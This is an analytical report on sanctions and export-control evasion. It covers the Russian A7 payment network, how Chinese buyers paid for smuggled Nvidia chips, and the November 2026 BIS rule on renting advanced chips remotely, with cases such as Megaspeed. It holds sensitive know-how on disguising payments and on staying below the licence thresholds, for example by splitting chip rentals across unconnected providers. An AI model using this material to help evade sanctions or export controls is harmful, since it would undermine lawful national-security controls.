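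Banks caught some of the payments. A7 first sent large sums through three small Kyrgyz banks, and some of the money went to accounts at Standard Chartered in Hong Kong, which had no direct relationship with those banks. Standard Chartered held a series of payments in February 2025, and A7's recipients there soon lost their accounts. A7 then moved much of its business to the United Arab Emirates. Its front companies opened accounts at First Abu Dhabi Bank and sent out $1.8 billion, about $500 million of it to other A7 fronts. The bank has since closed the accounts that the reporters identified.

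A7's true size is hard to establish. By January 2026 it claimed to have processed 7.5 trillion roubles, which the Treasury converted to $91.5 billion, or about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *U.S. Treasury cracks down on Russian shadow banking network funding Iran*. American investigators traced a little over $17 billion through the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026, as The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* reports. A7 has a reason to exaggerate because it advertises its reach to sell its service. The investigators' figure may be too low, because they can miss accounts and because debts that A7 nets internally never reach a bank.

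A7A5's transaction totals are even less useful as a measure of trade. CryptoSlate's *UK treats crypto network like a sanctioned bank* cites $93.3 billion in transactions in under a year. A token worth one dollar that changes hands ten times adds ten dollars to such a total, even if no goods are imported.

Much of what A7 pays for probably has no military use. Rowley (2026), in *Kremlin payment firm A7 has been pumping billions in ‘untraceable’ cash*, found that A7 took in at least 283 tons of rouble banknotes, worth more than $14 billion, in the nine months to July 2025. Traders who sell clothes and household appliances at Moscow's wholesale markets supplied a significant share of the cash. Most of the money was bound for China. Payments for military goods such as night-vision scopes are easier to hide among large numbers of payments for ordinary goods. A7 rejects the American accusations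 and says it has a modern compliance system.

Britain sanctioned A7 in May 2025, and the US Treasury listed a few A7 companies that August. On 1 October 2026 the Treasury designated the whole network a transnational criminal organisation, which blocks its property under American control. FinCEN also proposed to bar American financial institutions from sending money in transactions involving the network's sub-agents. It counted hundreds of them, with accounts at about 435 institutions in at least 83 countries, according to The National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network*.

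The proposal is more practical than a list of red flags. The Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) explains that FinCEN would give banks the names of the sub-agents over a secure portal, so a bank would not have to work out which trading company in Dubai was a front. But A7 can register new companies, so the list would need updating. A7 launched an international platform in mid-October, and a deputy head of Latvia's financial intelligence unit warned in late November that it was using AI to produce false invoices, according to Centrum.cz's *Ruský stroj na praní špinavých peněz expanduje*. Two months is too short to tell whether the October measures have reduced A7's business.

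### How smugglers paid for AI chips

American chip controls restrict what Chinese companies may buy, but do not stop them from sending dollars to the United States. The smugglers in three recent American prosecutions exploited this.

- In Texas, the owner of a company named Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. The company and its partners had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. It had received more than $50 million in bank transfers that originated in China.
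- In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over chips bought through a Tampa company that was registered as an estate agent and had never sold a property. The scheme received about $3.9 million from China. Some 400 older A100 chips got through before agents stopped later shipments.
- In California, prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 over shipments that a small firm, ALX Solutions, sent to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

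In its accounts of these cases, the Justice Department does not mention gold, netting, tokens or a lender. The buyers had the money and sent it by ordinary bank transfer. The smugglers had to disguise only the goods, which they did with false customer names and shipping papers.

The payments were still good evidence. In the California case, the customers listed on the export papers were in Southeast Asia, but someone else paid. Neither the bank nor customs could easily have noticed, because the bank did not see the export papers and customs did not see who had paid. Only an investigator who had both records could see that they did not match.

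In the public accounts of the three investigations, the payments are evidence of who the customer was, and none of the investigations is described as starting with a bank's report. Part of the California case came from a physical check, in which an American export official in Singapore could not find a supposed customer at its stated address. A careful bank might have wondered why a Tampa estate agent was receiving millions from China, but the payments could have looked like property purchases, since Chinese buyers do buy property in Florida.

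A larger scheme would give a bank even less evidence of evasion. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people in connection with about $2.5 billion of servers that a Southeast Asian company had ordered from an American manufacturer. They allege that many of the servers went on to China and that the defendants used dummy machines to fool inspectors. If the Southeast Asian company also paid for the servers, the payment would have matched the invoice, and a bank tracing it back from the United States would have found only an apparently genuine customer.

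### The price of getting round a ban

The fourth condition given at the start, that the buyer has no cheap substitute, depends on what these routes cost. A7 charged importers a commission of about 0.3 percent and often charged exporters nothing, according to leaked A7 documents reported in Moldova Live's *Ilan Shor has created a network of companies in Kyrgyzstan*. It probably charged exporters so little because it needed the foreign currency they earned. In 2024, when banks in third countries were rejecting Russian payments, Russian importers reported agents' fees of several percent. A7's commissions may not include what it earns on the exchange rate.

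Delays and failures add to the fee. BOFIT found that the prices of Chinese export-controlled goods rose 87 percent for Russia and 9 percent for other buyers. At those rates, a hypothetical machine that cost $1 million in 2021 would cost a Russian buyer $1.87 million in 2024 and a buyer elsewhere $1.09 million, a difference of $780,000.

The Russian buyer pays A7's 0.3 percent, or about $5,600. If its money is tied up for an extra 60 days, it loses about $64,600 at an interest rate of 21 percent (the Russian central bank's rate in early 2025). If one payment in five also fails and comes back after 30 days, there is one failure for every four successes, which adds an average of about $8,100 to the cost of each successful payment. The total is about $78,000, a tenth of the extra price. If the buyer instead paid an agent's fee of 5 percent, the total would be about $166,000, or a fifth.

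Most of the extra price in this example goes to sellers and middlemen, who charge for the risk and know that the buyer has few other suppliers. The difficulty of making payments therefore need not be what makes controlled goods expensive. Payment bans may still raise these markups indirectly by driving out sellers whose banks refuse Russian money.

Iran also seems to lose money to corruption and mismanagement in its shadow banking system. In August 2026 the U.S. Treasury said in *Treasury Dismantles Iranian Regime’s Global Clandestine Currency Networks* that these losses were substantial. The Treasury was announcing new sanctions and had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a front company legally owns the money in its account, and Iran can hardly sue in a foreign court to get it back.

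Chip smugglers who use ordinary bank transfers avoid nearly all of these payment costs. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with Nvidia's restricted B200 chips were selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. That premium pays for smuggling the goods. A buyer who accepts it is unlikely to give up because a payment ban adds another 4 or 5 percent.

### Stopped, delayed or dearer

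People debating whether such bans work often confuse three outcomes. A ban may prevent the buyer from ever getting the item or anything as good, delay the purchase, or only make it more expensive.

Kellerman's *Chasing the Smugglers* describes how police in Latvia seized a jig grinder, a machine that can grind metal with extreme precision, in 2022. Smugglers had shipped it from Connecticut to Riga on its way to Russia. The seizure stopped that purchase, but the buyer could have looked for another machine. Standard Chartered's hold on the Kyrgyz payments was closer to a delay, at least for A7, which had another route through the Emirates within months. Mark-ups are by far the best documented result.

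Trade figures measured in money can hide differences in how a ban affects imports. Suppose a Russian factory imports 100 components a month at $10 each, for a total of $1,000. If a ban stops 40 of them and the price holds, the monthly total falls to $600. If it delays all shipments by three months, the total falls to zero for three months and then returns to $1,000. If it raises the price to $17 and the factory cuts its order to 60, the total is $1,020. Customs figures would then show almost no change, although the factory receives 40 percent fewer components.

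A 2026 CSIS analysis of sensitive goods bound for Russia finds that imports largely recovered within about a year, mainly through China and Hong Kong.

The same analysis tracked trade as the United States sanctioned middlemen. Turkey's exports of sensitive goods to Russia fell through 2023 and 2024 as Washington listed more Turkish firms, while India's exports rose, followed later by those of other countries. When one route closed, another usually opened. Total trade through the middleman countries still fell, which suggests that the new routes did not fully replace the old ones, but the declines only loosely matched the dates of particular sanctions. Turkish banks were also refusing payments in 2024 because of Executive Order 14114, so the figures cannot separate the effect of listing suppliers from that of deterring banks.

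Trade through new middlemen can grow very quickly. Kellerman cites research by Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland on the countries of the Caucasus and Central Asia. Between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2023, EU exports of high-priority goods to these countries rose by 145 percent, and their own exports of such goods to Russia rose by almost 1,500 percent, though from a low base.

Sanctioning front companies one at a time cannot easily keep pace with evasion, because setting up a new front costs far less than investigating one. According to CSIS, about a third of those the United States was adding to its Russia sanctions list by 2025 were outside Russia, up from about 5 percent in 2022. In April 2026 the EU went back to banning goods, using for the first time a power it had created in June 2023 to forbid exports of certain sensitive technology to all of Kyrgyzstan. European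 customs officers no longer have to work out which Kyrgyz buyers of that technology are fronts, but the ban also cuts off Kyrgyz companies that wanted the equipment for themselves.

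## Controlling computing power when it is sold as a service

Even an export ban on a whole country, such as the EU's on Kyrgyzstan, depends on stopping goods at a border. If the Chilean company from the earlier example puts its $100 million of servers in a data centre in Santiago and rents them out, a customer in Beijing can use them the same afternoon, and customs officers have nothing to inspect.

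BIS set out to restrict such deals in November 2026, and lawyers dispute whether Congress had given it the power.

### Why renting was not exporting

The EAR apply to items, which are goods, software and technology (in export law, technical knowledge such as designs). They restrict sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and changing its user or use within a foreign country, which the regulations call a transfer (in-country). In January 2009 BIS concluded that a company selling processing time over a network does none of these things, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reaffirmed that conclusion in 2014. BIS took the same view of software that a foreign customer runs on an American server, as long as the customer cannot download it and receives no code or licence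 key.

Sending a customer the key to a program can be treated as an export even when letting the customer use the program remotely would not be. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes how the American company Lambda Research agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. Lambda had sold optical design software to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, and sent it USB dongles that unlocked the programs. BIS treated the dongles as a transfer of access information. It also objected to the automatic updates and support that Lambda provided, even though the software was too ordinary to appear on the control list. Under BIS's older advice, the subsidiary could probably have used the same programs on a server in the United States without an export.

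Cloud companies built their compliance systems on this distinction for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It became a strategic problem only after the chip controls of October 2022. Even then, Georgetown University's CSET told BIS in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, about the 2023 rule, that few Chinese organisations were seeking controlled chips through American cloud companies, because China's own computing was not yet far behind. CSET advised against restricting those companies.

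### Partial measures, 2023 to January 2026

The headquarters rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security put into effect in November 2023 applied to advanced chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" with a Chinese or other restricted parent. Chips for a Chinese cloud company's own data centre in Malaysia clearly needed a licence. The rule was harder to apply when a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese one. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly settle whether those chips were "for" the owner or the customer.

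The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. A customer that trains a model abroad normally wants to download the weights, and the download, unlike the training, crosses a border.

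In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so this control never took effect. Southeast Asian countries were meanwhile importing American AI chips in quantities out of proportion to the size of their economies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers, according to National Law Review, which attributes much of this to data centres built to serve China.

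In January 2026 BIS used chip export licences to regulate remote users without regulating the service itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and other chips rated below 21,000 TPP. Besides the volume cap and customer checks described earlier, the policy requires applicants to list the remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre receiving the chips must also limit the computing power it rents out for training or running models.

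BIS can impose these terms without authority over cloud services, because an applicant who refuses them does not get the chips. But the terms apply only to chips sold under these licences. At the time, a Malaysian data centre could buy the same chips without a licence, unless it was buying them for a Chinese company.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering whether to give BIS the power outright. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that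 the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, infers from this risk condition that the act might not cover some cloud services.

The bill's supporters spoke as if BIS did not yet have this power. Mike Lawler, the sponsor, told the House that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, a Democrat, was more careful and said that the laws did not "explicitly" cover it. Bill Huizenga argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

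The Senate's version is narrower than the House's. It covers only "foreign persons of concern", items on BIS's control list, and access through a "cloud infrastructure service". Its test is also stricter, because the Secretary must determine that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, while the House's test requires only that it could pose one. BIS might therefore have to wait for evidence of harm before acting.

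In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) objects to the word "infrastructure" in the Senate bill. The bill would cover a Chinese company that rents bare servers and runs its own training program. It would not cover a company that uploads its data to a cloud provider's training platform and lets the provider manage the servers, although that company could end up with the same model. IAPS wants the Senate to include such platforms.

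The House definition seems to go even further and cover finished software that customers use online, which would include AI models. The Commerce Department had already told the American developer Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Under BIS's cloud advice, a foreigner who types questions to a model on an American server has not received an export. IAPS found it unclear whether the letter covered such use, but Anthropic shut off access anyway.

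The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. WilmerHale noted on 18 November that it had not become law. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released a rule on 15 November without waiting for the Senate. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments until January.

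The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence" where its predecessors used "artificial intelligence". Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered items to get a licence if they know that the items are destined for a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The 2023 rule already covered these companies, which are from Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries.

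The covered items are advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, which is sold for use with these chips, has its own entry on the control list and is outside the scope of this section. A server built abroad is covered if it contains a covered chip, no matter how small the American share of its value. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no standing licence exceptions apply.

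"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as under General Prohibition Ten, but BIS also expects a chip seller under section 744.24 to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

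Suppose the Texan manufacturer asks the Chilean company who rents its servers, and the Chilean company replies that its customers' names are confidential. The manufacturer must then resolve the doubt before it ships, or apply for a licence. This puts the duty to investigate on a firm that is well placed to ask, because the manufacturer, unlike a bank that only moves the payment, understands the product and can hold back a $100 million order. But the manufacturer sees only the checks that the Chilean company has made, so it depends on what that company knows about its customers.

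The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage under which BIS would count a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or supplies them to it. A Singaporean firm that rents chips in Santiago to build a model for a client in Shenzhen clearly falls under this. The rule is less clear about a Singaporean start-up that runs a chatbot on 800 rented chips and has one Chinese client among hundreds. Its provider might have to count all 800 chips or only the client's share.

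Chips already in place can come under the rule if their use changes. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which binds whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. The Chilean company needs the licence if it signs a Chinese customer two years from now and crosses the threshold. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn their buyers of this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

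A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". That means losing future chips, which is a much more serious threat to a company that plans to expand than to one that has all the chips it wants.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. The exception spares Chinese-owned shopping and video apps. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and the data centre may provide access only for this purpose. Greenberg Traurig notes that the exception does not cover any system that generates new text, images, software or other content, even if it also makes recommendations. But the same chips that rank videos can also train a language model,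 so someone has to monitor what the customer runs.

The rule also restricted exports of the chips themselves to five countries where BIS considers diversion likely: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports there now need a licence whatever the use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In that case the exporter sends BIS a monthly report of the parties, products and quantities. The exemption does not apply to section 744.24, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to serve Chinese customers there above the threshold. BIS added that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten controls on chip sales to them.

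### Twelve million TPP in hardware

A data centre can give covered companies access to up to 757 H100s without a licence, because each is rated at 15,832 TPP and the limit is 12,000,000. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a 95th full server would exceed the limit. Fewer of the newer chips fit under the limit. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 54,000 TPP, so a GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 B300s, comes to 3,888,000. Three racks total about 11.7 million TPP, and a fourth needs a licence because it raises the total to about 15.6 million.

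This is a small installation. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them use roughly one megawatt before cooling. In guidance of May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts, according to National Law Review. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That limit applied to chips shipped to a buyer, while the new one applies to chips that restricted companies can use.

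The limit applies to each data centre, not to each customer. As WilmerHale reads it, BIS adds up the access of all covered companies at one site. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 80 H100s in Santiago, the total is 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, and the Chilean company needs a licence. If one Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, it can use 2,100 chips, but nobody needs a licence under section 744.24.

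The provision on linked data centres narrows this gap. Sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole count as one, even if they are connected only digitally, so an operator cannot put 400 chips in Santiago and 400 in Lima and sell them as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation also makes training harder for the customer, because three separate groups of 700 chips are a poor substitute for one cluster of 2,100. It matters much less for running models that the customer has already trained, since each copy of a model can run on its own.

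TPP also measures how fast the chips can work, not how long the customer rents them. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a month uses about 60,000 chip-days and takes the provider over the limit. A company that rents 700 for a year uses 255,500 chip-days and does not. Running continuously, those 700 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in the year, roughly twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The limit therefore mainly delays customers who are willing to wait.

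The 2023 control can apply below the threshold. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS interprets "for an entity" to include a Chinese company that is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. If the Chilean company owned only 1,200 H100s and expected to rent 700 of them to one Chinese company, that customer would use 58 percent of the computing power. The seller would therefore need a licence to supply the chips, even though 700 is below the limit in section 744.24.

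The rule does not by its terms cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States, according to National Law Review. Both controls depend on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so that control no longer stops a customer from downloading a model trained there. Both bills in Congress would cover these rentals, because they define remote access by the user's location relative to the chip.

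One company can therefore face quite different treatment for the same computing power. For example, a Chinese company with no military ties might want to use 800 H200s, which have the same TPP rating as H100s.

| How the company gets the computing power | Treatment under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Buys the chips for a data centre in China | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case if the January 2026 conditions hold |
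| Buys the chips for its own data centre in Chile | Licence needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Rents 800 of the 10,000 chips in a Chilean company's data centre | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |
| Rents 400 chips from each of two unconnected Chilean data centres, each with 10,000 | No licence needed |
| Rents 800 chips in Virginia | No licence needed |

### The dispute over legal authority

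BIS's best argument rests on ECRA, which lets it control in-country transfers, defined as changes in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. When a data centre in Santiago begins selling computing power to a Chinese company, BIS can argue that the use of its chips has changed even though they remain in the same rack. On this view, BIS is still regulating hardware, by attaching conditions to what the owner does with it. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the controls that already applied to chips bought by such companies.

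WilmerHale doubts that the statute gives BIS the authority for all of this. It sees the rule as a claim to regulate a service that foreigners provide, which departs from the advice BIS had given since 2009. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A critic could add that a company that rents out chips uses them the same way whoever the customer is.

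The Senate's failure to pass a bill proves little about what an existing statute means. The House bill would also cover every item under BIS's jurisdiction, including software, so it could be needed even if BIS already had a narrower power over chips. BIS's change of position is a more serious objection. Since 2024 American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they are likely to find a reading less persuasive if it contradicts the agency's earlier advice.

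The statutory argument also varies in strength across the rule. It is strongest when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer for the first time, because something changes at that point. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, because a data centre that served the customer before 19 November exports nothing and changes nothing by continuing. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in that case.

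The sharpest disagreement is over what the 2023 control already covered. BIS stated in the preamble that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to exports in which the Chinese company was the recipient or final user of the chips. According to BIS, it had always covered exports on such a company's behalf, including those to a data centre where the company was the main remote user. BIS said companies that broke the control "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centres significant but "contestable", and National Law Review compares them to a conjuring trick.

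BIS's reading is defensible, because the old advice and the 2023 control concern different events and can both be right. The advice addressed whether a cloud company exports something when it lets a customer log in. The control covered an earlier step, the shipment of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre, which is an export by any definition. If a Malaysian company orders 5,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them for five years, it is natural to say the chips are for the Chinese company.

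The difficult case is a customer with 51 percent of a shared data centre. The 2023 control sets no percentage, so an exporter could not have known that half was the line. CSET's comment is also evidence of how informed readers understood the control at the time. It treated the headquarters test as a solution to the problem of Chinese cloud companies' own data centres, and discussed rentals from American companies as a matter BIS had yet to decide. American courts can set aside a penalty if the government did not give fair notice of what the law prohibited, so an exporter accused over a shared data centre would have a good case.

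Even on BIS's reading, an exporter broke the rules only if it knew that a Chinese company would be the main user. An exporter that did know could disclose this voluntarily, which usually reduces the penalty but would concede a point of law that the exporter might win. BIS generally has five years to bring a case, so it has until late 2028 to act on shipments from late 2023. Anyone who now finances or services those chips while aware of the violation may also be violating General Prohibition Ten.

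A court may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. A company would therefore have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait to raise the point until BIS tried to penalise it. Data centres that depend on BIS's goodwill to get more chips also have little reason to challenge it.

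### Banning the service itself

Sanctions law avoids this argument because it can apply even when no item moves. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict a wide range of dealings with foreigners. Under Executive Order 14071, which President Biden signed in April 2022, the Treasury can name any category of service and forbid Americans to supply it to anyone in Russia.

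The Treasury used this power to ban quantum computing services from October 2022. From September 2024 it also banned IT consulting, along with support and cloud services for business-management and industrial-design software. A Russian factory can no longer lawfully pay an American company for design software that runs in a browser, even though the factory downloads nothing. The ban exempts services for some software that the Commerce Department permits. It does not cover renting AI chips to run the customer's own programs, although many of the largest Russian companies cannot rent them anyway because the Treasury has blocked those companies.

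The EU closed more of that gap. In December 2023 it banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies. In October 2025 it added AI services, including access to models and to platforms for training them, and high-performance computing, including computing on the graphics processors that run most AI. The ban applies to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. It has no threshold, so a French cloud company may not rent even one chip to a Moscow engineering firm for an hour. The American rule begins at 758 H100s.

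These bans are clearer than section 744.24, but they are primary sanctions and bind different people. A cloud company in Dubai with no European or American staff can rent H100s to the Moscow firm without breaking either service ban. Section 744.24 applies to the company once it passes 12 million TPP, because Russia is on the arms-embargo list and the chips are still subject to the EAR.

The United States has no general ban of this type for China. If a president imposed one, American cloud companies would have to refuse service to the customers it named, at their data centres in Virginia as well as abroad, regardless of the number of chips. A Malaysian company could still serve those customers below the BIS threshold, unless the Treasury also threatened it with secondary sanctions.

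## Who rents computing power, how they pay, and what providers' checks catch

A limit on rented computing power has little effect unless someone knows who is using the chips. Banks usually don't, because payment messages contain little detail. A cloud company should know more, since it signs the contract and runs the machines. But in the biggest rentals, one firm often owns the building, another owns the chips and a third uses them, and each may know only its own customer.

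### Chinese companies and their landlords

By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. They usually leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. The move offshore sped up after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek instead trained in China, where it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans. Other companies kept some work in China because Chinese rules stop them from sending a client's private data abroad to customise a model.

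The deals became very large in 2026. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes a plan for a company called Aolani to buy the chips from Aivres, an American server maker, for ByteDance to use. Aolani said at the time that it was operating about $100 million of hardware, or about 4 percent of the planned value.

Tencent had already rented Nvidia B200 chips near Osaka in Japan when it signed a larger lease with the American company Oracle, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). The lease would have given Tencent the use of about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia for five years, at a price of about $7 billion. In early November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not verify the report, and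 neither company commented (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). If the report is right, Oracle cancelled the deal because of talks with officials, before the November rule existed.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, discussed renting at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The White House had earlier accused Moonshot of accessing Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand.

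Chinese firms have also rented computing power in the United States. In 2024 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported, in *בסין משתמשים בשבבי אנבידיה למרות סנקציות שהטיל הבית הלבן*, that Amazon had refused to rent computing power to a Shanghai start-up. The start-up went to a service that pools chips from many owners, which arranged more than 400 servers with H100s in a California data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that is more than 3,200 H100s, over four times the limit that now applies abroad but not in California.

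The company that owns a data centre may have no direct dealings with the people who use its chips. Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia* (2025) reported that Oracle planned to lease whole buildings on the Indonesian island of Batam from DayOne, a Singapore company that grew out of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS. A Chinese customer of Oracle on that site would have no contract with DayOne. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that colocation operators, which supply only the building, power and cooling, may see little of who finally uses the chips, and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them anyway. Malaysia hosts most of this business, but its trade minister told The Star that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China.

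### Megaspeed

The best-documented provider is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out access to them across Southeast Asia. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). By December 2025, Bloomberg was describing it as Nvidia's biggest buyer in the region. US officials had been investigating since 2024 whether it had smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

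Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They total $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*. Some of the largest involve Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. One entry lists a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems, and another lists a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

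Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. If they are for similar machines, the deposit covered roughly the full price, and Alibaba was in effect lending Megaspeed the money to buy them. A ban on lending to Alibaba would not have affected this arrangement, because Alibaba was the one providing the credit. A customer that pays for the machines also looks much like one they were bought for, which is the test in the 2023 control.

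The records do not prove that anyone broke it. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that they do not name the final users, show whether Chinese firms logged in, or show hardware reaching China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Megaspeed affiliate, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a building owned by the Malaysian group YTL. On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it never diverted chips.

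Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who had once controlled Megaspeed. He returned 11 days later. China denies allegations that Alice Huang had links to its government.

A loan document revealed banned chips that payment records had not. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg found a banned rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre because its owner, a firm with close ties to Megaspeed, had pledged it as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The lender's filing gave the rack's serial number, and a public warranty database identified the model. Lenders want to know exactly what they can seize, so they record details that a bank moving money never sees. This lender was Chinese and had no reason to report the rack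 to Washington.

### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

There is no register of rentals, so researchers estimate. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and remote access, and estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Remote access and smuggling were the two least certain items.

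ChinaTalk then checked the total against demand. It estimated that serving all of China's AI users would keep about 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. If the chips that serve users are in use 55 percent of the time, about 431,000 are needed. Training takes about 128,000 more, for about 558,000 in all. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20 percent of all Chinese-controlled chips are in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million again.

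The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because ChinaTalk's range for that final share is 10 to 30 percent. The same calculation gives 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November rule, gives the best recent estimate of how much of China's computing power is rented. It puts remote access at roughly a fifth of the total, compared with more than a third in the April work. Among clusters large enough to train leading models, the rented share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and the drop since April came with a new model of China's supply, so it may not reflect any change in the market.

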